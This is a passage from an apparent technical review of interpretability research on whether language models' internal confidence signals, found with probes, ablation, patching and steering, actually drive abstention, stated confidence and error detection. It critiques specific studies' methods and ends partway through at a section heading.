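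Shuffling the right and wrong labels is a weak control for a correctness probe. Researchers test these probes on new questions, where memorised labels don't help, so a probe trained on shuffled labels should score about 0.5 anyway. A more demanding control would give every topic a random label. A probe that can learn those labels can also learn how accurate the model is on each topic. Even a probe that passes this control might be reading a number the model doesn't use, such as c, so researchers also need to intervene on the model.

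### Removing the signal

Ablation tests whether the model needs the signal. The simplest version removes the part of the hidden state that lies along the probe's direction:

h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ,

where ŵ is w scaled to length 1. Researchers often take a large change in performance as evidence that the model needs the decoded information, and no change as evidence that it doesn't. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows that neither conclusion follows, because the information may still be there.

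Suppose the model stores the same value twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Ablating that copy leaves (0, y). If later layers read only the second copy, the model works as before, although it still depends on y. If they read only the first copy, the model fails, although y is still available. A new probe trained on the ablated states would recover y perfectly in both cases.

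Jiang found this kind of redundancy in small networks trained on tasks such as tracking whether a string has contained an odd or even number of 1s. In one network, a probe had an accuracy of 0.987 before ablation, and a new probe trained after ablation had 0.988. Jiang then removed one direction at a time, training a new probe after each step, until accuracy fell to chance or 100 of the 128 possible directions were gone.

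On the odd-or-even task and a similar one, removing a single direction reduced accuracy by at most 4.9%. But removing the whole set of directions eliminated 78% to 98% of the networks' above-chance accuracy in nine of ten cases, while removing the same number of random directions eliminated at most 3.9%. This shows that the networks relied on the information even though they didn't depend on any single direction.

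Removing many directions can also damage other functions. On a task about nested brackets, removing 100 random directions reduced the networks' above-chance accuracy by 31% to 64%, so a large drop there is little evidence that the networks used the decoded information. A null result is also inconclusive, because a model might still hold the information in a nonlinear form that linear probes miss.

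### Putting a signal in

Patching and steering test whether changing the signal is enough to change behaviour. In patching, researchers replace a hidden state with one from another run. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had two models solve problems step by step. They then copied single hidden states from the reasoning into runs where the models had to answer at once. On average, 17% of the copied states led LLaMA 3.1 8B to the right answer, compared with 28% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

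These states were enough to produce a right answer, but a whole hidden state carries many kinds of information, possibly including the answer itself, so a patch from a confident run would change more than confidence. Researchers can instead patch only the component along the probe's direction. But Jiang cites work by Makelov and colleagues showing that even this can activate a normally dormant pathway and change the output as if the model had been using the feature.

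Steering adds a chosen vector v to the hidden state, giving h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. A large α may produce a state that the model would never reach by itself, and the model's behaviour there may reveal little about how it normally works. Mehrafarin and Konstas point out that steering changes both the length and the direction of the hidden state, and can make the generated text worse. They rotate the hidden state instead, which keeps its length fixed.

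A probe's weights can also be a poor choice for v. Suppose the hidden state is (s + n, n), where s is confidence and n is something unrelated. The best probe has weights (1, −1), because subtracting the second number from the first leaves s. Steering along these weights gives (s + n + α, n − α), which raises confidence by 2α but also lowers n by α, so any change in behaviour could come from n. The difference between the average states for high and low confidence lies along (1, 0), and steering along that direction changes only s.

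### Minimum controls

Before attributing an effect to the decoded signal, researchers should compare it with the effect of equally large changes along random directions. If the model's behaviour changes equally in both cases, the cause is probably general disruption. This test can be too easy to pass, because the hidden states may hardly vary along random directions. Jiang therefore also used random directions along which the states varied about as much as they did along the probe's direction.

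A dose-response curve shows how the effect grows with the size of the intervention. If a small intervention makes a model slightly more likely to decline to answer and a larger one makes it much more likely, the signal is a plausible cause. An effect that appears only at extreme strengths could come from forcing the model into an unnatural state.

The intervention should also change the behaviour the signal is meant to control and leave unrelated behaviour alone. Lowering a confidence signal should make the model hedge or decline more often, but it shouldn't make its grammar worse or stop it from copying a sentence. If unrelated abilities also get worse, increased hedging is weak evidence about confidence.

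### Features that the probe and the model share

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of a truth probe's direction affect a model's answers. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements, told it to respond incorrectly, and recorded whether it answered "True" or "False". Their probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

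To break the probe's direction into parts, they used a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that approximates each hidden state as a sum of feature directions, only a few of which are active at once:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is how strongly it is active. The autoencoder had 16,384 features, and Tiwari and colleagues ranked them in two ways:

- The probe ranking used |w·dᵢ|, which is large when the feature's direction lines up with the probe's.
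- The model ranking used the average size of ∂M/∂fᵢ, where M is the model's output score for "True" minus its score for "False". This derivative is large when a small change in the feature would shift the answer a lot.

The rankings overlapped little, with only 12 features in the top 100 of both, though chance would produce fewer than one. Tiwari and colleagues then removed sets of features from the hidden state and counted how often the answer flipped. Removing 16 features that ranked high in both flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped about 1%. Every output was still a valid "True" or "False", so the model had not simply broken down.

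Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's output more than removing the shared features did, but it changed the model's answers less. A probe can therefore rely heavily on features that have little effect on the model's answers. The difference in the effect on answers was smaller when the researchers ranked features on half the data and tested them on the other half. In that test, removing the shared features flipped 12.2% of answers, and removing the probe-only features flipped 8.5%.

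The title suggests a more negative result than the experiments support. Removing the probe's entire direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the model was sensitive to what the probe read. The probe ranking also ignored how active each feature was. When the researchers accounted for activity, 16 features chosen for their contribution to the probe's output flipped 17.6% of answers, more than the 16 shared features did.

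The direction of the flips also suggests that the model used the truth signal. In a test on 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, partly because the model had said "True" to 710 of the statements. But factual accuracy also fell from 40% to 33%, so roughly 74 of the 90 flips turned a correct answer into an incorrect one. We would expect this if the features had been helping the model call true statements true.

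The flip rate rose to 31% when the researchers removed 96 shared features, then fell to 10% when they removed all 126. Tiwari and colleagues explain that the lowest-ranked features pushed the answer in the opposite direction. Testing only the full removal would have badly underestimated the effect.

### Removing information about correctness

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) intervened on correctness probes, which are closer to confidence. They ran 16 models on 800 problems in maths, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. They trained probes to predict one model's correctness and then applied them to another model's hidden states. There they were 66% accurate, compared with 62.9% for always predicting the more common outcome.

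Usama and Chang tested whether the models used this information by removing the directions that best predicted correctness. Only 1.5% of answers changed. The researchers call the information *epiphenomenal*, meaning it is present but has almost no effect on what the model does.

The first version of this test used few problems, because only 5 of the 800 had been solved by all 14 core models. When the researchers included problems that at least 10 of the 14 had solved, the share of changed answers rose to 5.5%, ranging from 3% to 7% across eight models. They report no comparison with random directions, so it is unclear how much of this small effect came from removing information about correctness.

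Usama and Chang warn that imprecise targeting could explain the low rate. The correctness signal might be concentrated in individual attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, rather than spread across the hidden state. They switched off single heads in six models, and switching off the most influential head in each changed between 20% and 63% of answers. But this removes everything the head contributes, so they interpret these figures as measuring the head's general importance.

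Another possible explanation is that the models store redundant copies of the signal. A linear probe for a yes-or-no label has only one weight vector, so the ablation may have removed very few directions. Usama and Chang don't report training a new probe afterwards to check whether the information was gone. The 1.5% therefore shows that the answers barely depended on the removed directions, but the models may still have used information about correctness stored elsewhere.

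### Steering a diffusion model

Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2027), in *Unsure but Certain*, measured both which answer a model gave and how strongly it favoured that answer. They studied LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which fills in a blank answer over several steps, starting with its most confident predictions. When they added typing errors to school maths problems, the model's accuracy fell from 56% to 37%, but its average output confidence stayed at about 0.98. A linear probe on the answer's hidden states ranked right answers above wrong ones better than output confidence did (AUROC 0.665 compared with 0.575).

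They then steered the model along the probe's direction. If u is the probe's weight vector, they added αd to the hidden state of every answer token, where

d = u / ‖u‖², so that u·d = 1.

This push raises the probe's total, before the sigmoid, by exactly α, so a push of 4 would raise the decoded confidence from 0.5 to 0.98. The experiment varied α from −4 to 4 on 200 problems and compared the results with those of equal-sized pushes in random directions.

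The probability that the model gave to its own answer fell steadily but only slightly as α increased. Its logarithm fell by 0.0016 for each unit of α, so even an α of 4 would lower the probability by only about 0.6%. Steering along random directions had a smaller, opposite effect. Accuracy didn't clearly change when the model generated new answers to 100 problems under the same steering, and neither did the probability of the correct answer.

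Yadav and colleagues conclude that the direction affects confidence but doesn't control correctness. The random controls and the dose-response curve support an effect specific to that direction. But raising the decoded number made the model favour its answer slightly less, whether the answer was right or wrong. If the probe had decoded the model's confidence in that answer, the model should have favoured it more.

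That result is weak evidence against the view that this probe reads the model's credence. The effect was tiny, and steering along the probe's weights may also have changed unrelated quantities. The researchers suggest that the model favours a solution because it is coherent, even when the typing errors have led it to solve the wrong problem.

### What a confidence signal should change

A confidence variable should affect whether a model hedges, abstains or revises an answer, but it need not affect which answer the model prefers. A doctor who becomes less sure of a diagnosis may order another test and still think that diagnosis is the most likely.

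The same is true of output probabilities. Suppose a model gives three possible answers the scores 3, 1 and 0, and converts each score z into a probability proportional to e^(z/T). Raising T spreads the probability more evenly without changing the order:

| T | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

The first answer is the most probable in both rows. But if the model abstains whenever its highest probability is below 0.7, it will answer in the first row and abstain in the second. An experiment that counted only changes in the most probable answer would find no effect, even though the intervention had changed whether the model answered.

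The low flip rate in Usama and Chang's study therefore doesn't refute the credence reading. A correctness probe decodes a number about whichever answer the model gives, and lowering that number doesn't supply a different answer. In Mehrafarin and Konstas's study, for example, a probe could distinguish, within a task, which of LLaMA's reasoning states would lead to a right answer, with an average AUROC of 0.84. Rotating the hidden state towards a direction made for each question using the answer key raised accuracy from 46% to 85%. Rotating it towards the average of these directions over all the questions in a task left accuracy at 46%, because a signal common to many questions can't supply the answer to each one.

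True-or-false questions are different because the answer depends directly on the model's credence in the statement. A model answering truthfully should switch from "True" to "False" if its credence falls from 0.8 to 0.2. Checking whether answers flip is therefore a reasonable test of a truth probe. Tiwari and colleagues found that removing their probe's direction flipped some answers, but their instruction to answer incorrectly makes the result harder to interpret, because a model following it would answer "False" when its credence was high.

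Unchanged answers don't support the credence reading either, because we would also expect them if the model didn't use the decoded signal. A better test would be to steer the signal and see whether the model abstains, or to patch it and see whether the model's stated confidence changes.

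## Does internal confidence decide whether a model answers or abstains?

Language models abstain more often when they are less confident, and researchers can make them abstain more or less by changing their hidden states. The most detailed evidence comes from a four-phase experiment by Kumaran and colleagues. They measured each model's confidence when it had to answer, gave it the option to abstain, steered its hidden states, and told it how confident it had to be before answering. The results are good evidence that confidence affects abstention, although the steering may also have directly changed the tendency to abstain.

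### Measuring confidence before the model can abstain

In phase 1, four models answered 1,000 factual questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. Each question had one right answer and three wrong ones, and the researchers recorded the probability each model gave its choice. The raw probabilities were too high, so the researchers divided the answer scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities. They used 1,000 other questions to choose a constant that made the probabilities match the model's accuracy. For GPT-4o, which got 63.7% of the questions right, the constant was 4.1.

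Phase 2 used the same questions but added abstaining as a fifth option. The prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest was 69.1%, only slightly higher than before.

The confidence scores came from phase 1, so the option to abstain can't have influenced them. Kumaran and colleagues used them to predict abstention with the formula

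Pr(abstain) = sigmoid(β₀ + β₁ × confidence + β₂ × difficulty).

The study measured difficulty by GPT-4o's success rate over 20 runs with the answers in different positions. It also used a retrieval score, which reflected how closely Wikipedia text matched the question, and ten numbers that summarised the question's meaning. With all the predictors included, confidence had a standardised effect of 0.99, so a rise of one standard deviation in confidence cut the odds of abstaining by a factor of about 2.7. The effects of the other predictors were about a tenth as large.

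The comparison with difficulty is the most convincing, because a model's success rate over repeated attempts is a strict control. Phase 1 confidence predicted abstention much better than this rate did. The other controls are weaker because the ten numbers kept only 23% of the variation in the question vectors, and the Wikipedia search failed for 32% of the questions, which then received a retrieval score of 0.

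The formula also gives a threshold, the confidence at which the model abstains half the time. Kumaran and colleagues put it at about 77% for GPT-4o, but the coefficients they publish for a version that uses only confidence imply 56% (2.746 / 4.871), so the exact figure is uncertain. The model shifts gradually from abstaining to answering as confidence rises. Near the threshold, raising confidence by 10 percentage points lowers the probability of abstaining by about 12 points.

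### Hidden states that carry confidence but little accuracy

The researchers also trained linear probes on Gemma 3 27B's hidden states from phase 1, at the last token before the answer. These probes were trained to predict the two confidence measures, not whether the answer was right. At layer 37, they explained 58% of the variance in log-probability confidence and 39% in verbal confidence. Probes at the end of the question, before the answer options, explained essentially none of either. The question's topic is already available at that point, so detecting the topic can't explain the later result.

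A probe on the same hidden states predicted correctness poorly, with an AUROC of 0.59, slightly below that of log-probability confidence. Kumaran and colleagues then removed the part of this probe's output that the two confidence measures could explain, and the remainder did not predict abstention (AUROC 0.51).

This result suggests that abstention depends on confidence even when confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, which is how a credence would work. If Gemma had also used some other internal sign that an answer was wrong, then among answers given with equal confidence it should have abstained more often on the wrong ones, and the remainder should have predicted abstention. But a probe with an AUROC of 0.59 detects very little about accuracy, so Gemma could have used a sign of error that the probe missed.

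A probe trained to predict abstention from the phase 1 states still had an AUROC of 0.77 after the researchers controlled for both confidence measures. Controlling for difficulty, question meaning and retrieval scores only lowered this to 0.75. So before Gemma had the option to abstain, its hidden states contained information about whether it would that neither confidence measure captured. This information could be a more accurate representation of the model's confidence, which both measures estimate with noise. It could also be a tendency to abstain on certain combinations of question and answers, whatever the model's confidence. Kumaran and colleagues leave open what it is.

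### Changing confidence and changing the rule

Phase 3 tested causation by steering Gemma 3 27B. For each question, the researchers calculated a margin

m = (probability of the best answer) − (probability of abstaining).

They selected 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly, 25 with high margins and 25 with low ones, and used the difference between the two groups' average hidden states as the steering vector. They then added or subtracted this vector at the last token of the prompt on 500 new questions, at strengths of up to 6% of the hidden state's usual length.

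Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Between these extremes, the abstention rate changed steadily with steering strength.

Accuracy changed much less. Gemma got 59.2% of its answers right under the strongest low-confidence steering and 53.7% under the strongest high-confidence steering. These figures imply that about 51% of the additional answers it gave under high-confidence steering were right, so low-confidence steering made Gemma withhold roughly as many right answers as wrong ones. If the signal mainly identified errors, more of the withheld answers should have been wrong. The result fits a confidence signal that is only loosely related to accuracy, but also a general tendency to abstain.

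In phase 4, the models were told to abstain if their confidence was below a threshold of T%, with T varying from 0 to 100. For GPT-4o, the threshold and phase 1 confidence had similar standardised effects on abstention (1.03 and 1.09), while the effect of difficulty was 0.05. The models differed in how closely they followed the instruction. The last column of the table shows the threshold at which each model abstained half the time when its phase 1 confidence was 80%. A model that compared this confidence with the threshold and weighed both equally would reach that point at a threshold of 80%.

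| Model | Abstained in phase 2 | Implied threshold in phase 2 | Instructed threshold for abstaining half the time at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57% | 77% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27% | 38% | 54% |
| Qwen 80B | 44% | 68% | 67% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82% | 74% | 76% |

DeepSeek came closest to following the instruction literally. GPT-4o often abstained even when its confidence was well above the threshold. The original wording had little effect on Gemma, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that made it abstain most at a threshold of 100%. This shows that Gemma can apply a threshold, but not that it usually does when asked.

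Kumaran and colleagues argue that the instruction changes the decision rule and has little effect on the underlying confidence, because phase 1 confidence predicts abstention at every threshold. That result supports treating confidence and threshold as separate inputs to the decision. But phase 1 confidence was measured in a separate run without the instruction, so the instruction couldn't have changed it, and the model's confidence during phase 4 might have been different.

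### What did the steering change?

The main problem with phase 3 is that a margin can be high either because the model strongly favours one answer or because it gives little probability to abstaining. The high-margin and low-margin groups differed in both ways. The average probability of the best answer was 0.64 in the high-margin group and 0.29 in the low-margin group, while the average probability of abstaining was 0.12 and 0.27. The steering vector may therefore combine confidence in an answer with a tendency not to output "5", the token for abstaining. The hidden states from phase 1 contained information about abstention beyond both confidence measures, which the vector could have picked up.

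Kumaran and colleagues tried to separate confidence from the decision rule with a mediation analysis, which divides an effect among the routes it might take. They attributed 67% of the steering effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to the real answers, and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. But they measured the first route by the change in the margin m, and Gemma always chose its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when m was negative. Any intervention that makes the model abstain must therefore lower m, whatever it does to the model's confidence in its answer.

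A simple calculation shows the problem. Without steering, Gemma gave an average probability of 0.37 to its best answer and 0.25 to abstaining. Suppose an intervention triples the weight of the abstain token and changes nothing else:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Best answer | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Other three answers together | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Abstain | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Best answer's share of the four answers | 0.49 | 0.49 |

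The model now abstains and the margin has fallen by 0.37, so the analysis would record a large shift in confidence. But the model's preference for its best answer over the other three has not changed.

The researchers found a similar problem in phase 4, where the answer probabilities already reflected the decision to abstain, so they used phase 1 confidence instead. The mediation analysis in phase 3 relies on probabilities contaminated in the same way. Its percentages also can't be read as shares of a whole, because the three parts add up to 132% when the remaining direct effect, 39% of the total, is included. This can happen because the model of abstention is nonlinear.

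The experiment rules out some other explanations. Gemma had answered all 50 questions correctly, so the vector can't simply be the difference between right and wrong answers. The researchers also balanced the positions of the chosen answers, so the vector isn't a preference for a particular digit from 1 to 4. Controlling for difficulty in the mediation analysis changed the 67% figure only to 71%. But the researchers report no comparison with random directions, and none of these controls separates confidence from a tendency to abstain.

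A cleaner vector would contrast confident answers with unconfident ones, using hidden states from phase 1, when the model couldn't abstain. Researchers could check its effect by measuring the best answer's share of the four answers, as in the last row of the table. Kumaran and colleagues used such shares to compare phases 1 and 2, but not to analyse the steering. Changing how the model abstains, for example by having it write "I don't know", would also help, because a vector that only suppresses the token "5" should then lose its effect.

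### Known and unknown names

An earlier study found a signal that affects refusals without using any refusals to find it. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a name known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders to find features that were active on one group of names but not the other, and scored each feature by

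s = (share of known names that activate it) − (share of unknown names that activate it),

or the reverse for unknown names. The best features worked for all four types of name. One was active on the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another on the invented title "Turquoise Submarine".

The autoencoders came from the base version of the models, before the fine-tuning that teaches them to decline questions, but Ferrando and colleagues found that the features also affected refusals in the fine-tuned version. When they asked the smaller model 100 questions about unknown names, adding the unknown-name feature made it refuse nearly every time, while adding the known-name feature made it refuse slightly less often. The model normally declined to answer when asked about an invented player called Wilson Brown, but it made up an answer when they added the known-name feature.

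The Wilson Brown example fits the credence reading well. The intervention gave the model no knowledge about the player, but the model behaved as if it had some. If the feature represents a sense of familiarity, the model's behaviour here followed that sense rather than the model's chance of being right.

The steering may have forced the model into an unnatural state, because the added vectors were about twice as long as the hidden states themselves. Kumaran and colleagues never added vectors longer than 6% of the hidden states' length. Removing the signal is more convincing because it doesn't require such a large addition. When Ferrando and colleagues changed the model's weights so that no component could write in the unknown-name direction, refusals fell sharply. Steering had weaker effects in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

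Familiarity with a name differs from credence in an answer. A model may answer many questions about LeBron James correctly but be unable to name his mathematics teacher. A signal computed at his name, before the rest of the question, can't vary with what is asked about him, as a credence would have to. The probes of Ashuach and colleagues kept much of their performance when they had access only to the names and nouns in a question, so they may have relied partly on features such as familiarity.

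Ferrando and colleagues found that the unknown-name features reduce attention to the name in the later parts of the model that normally retrieve facts about it. The model might then refuse because retrieval has failed, without any separate signal of doubt. Similarly, we could get a person to decline to give a phone number by making them forget it or by making them doubt that they remember it correctly.

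### Committing to an answer already given

If a model has already answered, researchers can ask whether it stands by that particular answer. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and then, in separate prompts, state their confidence in the answer and decide whether to show it to a user or abstain. The study compares how well each confidence measure predicts this decision with how well it predicts correctness:

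gap = AUROC for the decision − AUROC for correctness.

Across two question sets and four models without extended reasoning, the median gap was 0.13 for verbal confidence and 0.02 for log-probability confidence. In four reasoning models, the median gap for verbal confidence was 0.16. Verbal confidence therefore predicts the model's behavior better than it predicts whether the model is right.

As Kumaran points out, this gap alone doesn't show that verbal confidence contains anything besides an estimate of correctness. Suppose a model estimates its chance of being right and abstains whenever the estimate is below 0.5. The estimate predicts whether the model abstains perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but predicts correctness less well because some answers with an estimate of 0.8 are wrong and some with 0.3 are right.

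The study used linear regression to remove from each measure the part that the other could predict. The table gives the AUROC of each remainder, averaged over the eight combinations of model and question set.

| What remains | Predicting the decision | Predicting correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence, after removing log-probability confidence | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Log-probability confidence, after removing verbal confidence | 0.63 | 0.69 |

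The remaining part of verbal confidence predicts whether the model answers or abstains, but not whether its answer is right. Kumaran concludes that verbal confidence reflects the model's readiness to commit to an answer.

The prompts allow another explanation. The model sees its earlier answer both when it states its confidence and when it decides whether to commit to it, whereas log-probability confidence is measured when the model first answers. A second assessment of the answer could therefore affect both the stated confidence and the decision. If that assessment is poor, it will predict the decision but not whether the answer is correct. It could still be the model's credence, just as a gambler with a worthless system for picking horses can be very sure of his pick and bet accordingly. Kumaran accepts that a poor estimate can count as confidence, and argues only that this confidence is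 tied more closely to behaviour than to truth.

Probes on Gemma 4 31B showed a similar contrast. From the hidden state just after the model's answer, before the prompt mentioned abstaining, one probe predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, and another predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of only 0.66. At the end of the question, before the options and the answer, the AUROCs were 0.68 for abstention and 0.53 for correctness. So most of the information about the decision appears once the model has processed the options and its answer. But another model reading the same text might also predict the decision, so comparing with external probes would be as useful here as it is for correctness.

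Kumaran also reports that the two probes' directions were almost perpendicular (cosine −0.01). This is weaker evidence of separate signals than it seems. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, and noise in the fitted weights pushes the cosine towards zero even if the signals are related. The difference in AUROC is better evidence that a correctness probe misses much of what determines abstention.

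*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) reports a case in which a model repeated its wrong answers and a correctness probe's scores rose, yet the model usually abstained when it could. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same wrong answer to 81 trivia questions when asked again. A probe fitted to its first answers gave higher scores after the repeated question in nearly all these cases. When the model was allowed to abstain, it did so on 94% of these questions. It also abstained on 62% of the questions for which it had repeated a right answer, so its abstentions separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of only 0.66.

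Finally, Kumaran steered Gemma 4 with two vectors that avoid the main fault of the phase 3 vector. One contrasted high with low verbal confidence, and the other contrasted high with low log-probability confidence. Kumaran built both from hidden states recorded before the model had the option to abstain, balancing the answer positions and using only correct answers for the log-probability vector. The vectors had a cosine of 0.35 to 0.48 in the layers tested, so Kumaran subtracted from each its component along the other, just as ablation removes a probe's direction from a hidden state. Both resulting vectors changed how often the model abstained on 200 new questions. Steering towards low verbal confidence raised abstention, while steering towards high verbal confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model rarely abstained to begin with.

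The log-probability result is better evidence that a credence affects abstention, because that vector comes from how strongly the model favoured its answer when it gave it. But a decision probe can also predict whether the model will later abstain from the hidden states used for both vectors, with an AUROC of 0.94. Low-confidence answers are more likely to end in abstention, so either vector may partly reflect a tendency to abstain. Researchers could reduce this problem by contrasting confident and unconfident answers that get the same score from the decision probe. If steering along that difference still changed how often the model abstained, a tendency to abstain that the probe can detect would not explain the effect well.

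## Do stated confidence and hedging come from the state the probe reads?

When a model rates its answer "highly likely" to be right, the rating may come from an assessment the model had already made, or the model may be producing a plausible rating because someone asked. If the rating comes from an earlier assessment and a probe decodes the same state, that state explains the model's stated confidence as well as whether it abstains. Experiments on ratings support the first explanation, but the state behind the ratings doesn't seem to be the one that correctness probes find.

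### Where a rating comes from

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested two hypotheses about when a model computes its confidence. The *just-in-time* hypothesis is that the model works out its confidence only when a prompt asks for it. The *cached retrieval* hypothesis is that the model evaluates its answer as soon as the answer is complete, stores the result, and retrieves it if a rating is needed later.

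The researchers showed Gemma 3 27B a trivia question and the answer it had given earlier, followed by a line break and a request for a confidence rating that ended with a colon. Each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the hidden state at the line break can't reflect the request. If changing that state changes the rating, the state must already contain something the rating depends on.

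The table shows what happened when they intervened at the line break, at the next token and at the final colon.

| Intervention | Line break after the answer | Next token | Final colon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer towards high or low confidence | Rating shifts, most in layers 21–25 | No effect | Rating shifts, most in layers 30–35 |
| Corrupt the answer, then restore one state | Rating partly recovers | No recovery | Rating almost fully recovers |
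| Replace the state with an average | Partial disruption | No effect | Partial disruption |
| Swap in the state from another question | Rating moves towards that question's | No effect | Same, but in later layers |

The swap is the most informative test. When the researchers put the state from a low-confidence question into a run on a high-confidence one, the rating fell, even though the question and answer in the prompt were unchanged. Swaps between two questions with similar confidence had no such directional effect. So the state at the line break carries something about confidence that applies across questions, not just the content of one answer. The altered states stayed within the range that occurs naturally, so the effects are unlikely to be artifacts of an unnatural state.

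To trace the information's route, the researchers blocked attention between particular tokens, using a shorter prompt that asked for a rating from 0 to 9. Blocking the colon's attention to the line break changed up to 21% of ratings, while blocking its attention to the question and answer changed about 10%, no more than a control did. Blocking the line break's attention to the answer changed about 20%, in earlier layers. The information therefore seems to flow from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

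This can't be the only route, because each block left most ratings unchanged. With the longer prompt, blocking the colon's attention to the line break had no effect, perhaps because the information travelled through the hundred or more tokens in between. Kumaran and colleagues therefore describe cached retrieval only as the dominant pathway in their experiments. They found similar results in Qwen 2.5 7B, and in Gemma on maths and exam questions.

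### More than token probabilities

In a *first-order* account of confidence, the signal that selects an answer also determines how confident the agent is in it. A language model's confidence rating would then reflect only how probable the answer tokens were. In a *second-order* account, a partly separate process evaluates the answer after the agent has chosen it. The distinction comes from research on human and animal decisions, where it helps explain how someone can press a button and immediately realise it was the wrong one.

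Kumaran and colleagues found that six measures based on token log-probabilities together explained only 10% of the variance in Gemma's ratings, while the state at the line break explained 38%. Another analysis in the paper gives about 75% for the line break, so the exact figure is uncertain. Steering, patching and ablation at the last token before the answer had no effect on the rating. That token's final hidden state produces the probabilities for the first answer token.

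These results favour a second-order account, but the comparison slightly disadvantages the first-order account because log-probabilities also depend on an answer's wording. The share of sampled answers that agree in meaning would be a better first-order measure. If that share explained the ratings as well as the line-break state does, the 10% figure would be weak evidence for the second-order account.

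Probes alone would have been misleading about where the model stores the confidence it reports, because they could also decode confidence and correctness from the token after the line break, where none of the interventions changed the rating. Even the 38% may include information that doesn't affect the rating, because it comes from layer 40, and information seems to move from the line break to the colon earlier, in layers 30 to 36.

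### Which errors does a model notice?

A second-order evaluation should help a model notice its own mistakes, but a first-order system can notice some of them too. Suppose a model gives its best answer a probability of 0.3 and ten alternatives 0.07 each. The best answer is still more likely wrong than right, so a model that rejected every answer below 0.5 would catch many errors without a second evaluation. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) therefore make too strong a claim in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* when they argue that a first-order system can't notice its mistakes at all because it always has the most confidence in the answer it chose. The more important question is whether the strength of the original preference predicts which errors the model notices.

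Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 TriviaQA questions and rated its confidence. When shown each answer again, it judged whether the answer was correct and then answered the question once more. It judged 98% of its right answers correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first answers to 79.2% on the second.

Over all the answers, log-probabilities and verbal confidence predicted correctness about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.74. But they differed sharply in predicting which wrong answers Gemma would flag:

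| Predictor | AUROC for flagging, among wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Token log-probabilities | 0.48 |
| Verbal confidence | 0.74 |
| Probe at the line break after the answer | 0.96 |

Gemma's confidence rating therefore predicts fairly well whether it will notice a mistake, while the probability of the answer tokens doesn't predict this at all. A first-order account based on token probabilities can't explain that difference.

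The 0.96 measures how well the probe predicts whether Gemma will say "no". It can't measure how well the probe detects wrong answers, because every answer in this comparison is wrong. The researchers also trained the probe on Gemma's yes-or-no replies, which gave it an advantage over the rating. The result shows that Gemma's verdict is largely fixed by the line break, before the prompt asks for one. It doesn't show that Gemma internally detects the 68% of errors that it accepts.

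An outside observer might predict some of these verdicts too. A classifier using the words and lengths of the questions and answers reached an AUROC of only 0.56 over all the answers, which rules out simple textual cues. But another language model might do better, so these verdicts also need a comparison with an external probe.

Gemma was better at judging answers attributed to someone else than its own. The researchers measured this with d′, which is 0 when a model accepts right and wrong answers equally often and grows as it separates them better. It was 1.67 for Gemma's own answers. For answers attributed to someone else, it was 2.57 when the wrong answers were plausible inventions by another model and 5.08 when they were unrelated to the question. The evaluation therefore seems to measure how well an answer fits the question, regardless of who gave it. This is consistent with a credence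 in a proposition, which shouldn't depend on who stated it.

### From noticing an error to correcting it

Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it flagged and 27% of the wrong ones it accepted. About a third of the new answers were right. Verbal confidence didn't predict which ones were right (AUROC 0.52), and the state at the line break predicted this only modestly (0.61).

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that this state contains information about whether the model has the knowledge to fix its mistake. The evidence is weak for Gemma on trivia. The classifier based on words and lengths reached 0.585 when predicting whether second answers were correct, so the hidden state adds very little if the two figures refer to the same set of answers. The evidence is stronger for Qwen 2.5 7B, where the probe reached 0.77 and the best combination of behavioural measures reached 0.57.

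Patching shows that the state at the line break can affect error detection. On 1,000 questions, corrupting the answer tokens lowered d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the original state at the line break, in layer 30 alone, raised it to 0.89:

recovery = (0.89 − 0.09) / (1.17 − 0.09) ≈ 74%.

Restoring the token after the line break did nothing, although probes could predict Gemma's verdict from that token too.

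Removing only the line-break state also had no effect, because the last token of the answer carries much of the same information. Ablating that token in layer 27 gave a d′ of 0.82, and ablating both gave 0.31. The line-break state is thus enough to restore most of Gemma's error detection, but Gemma doesn't depend on it when the answer is intact.

### Perpendicular directions for accuracy and ratings

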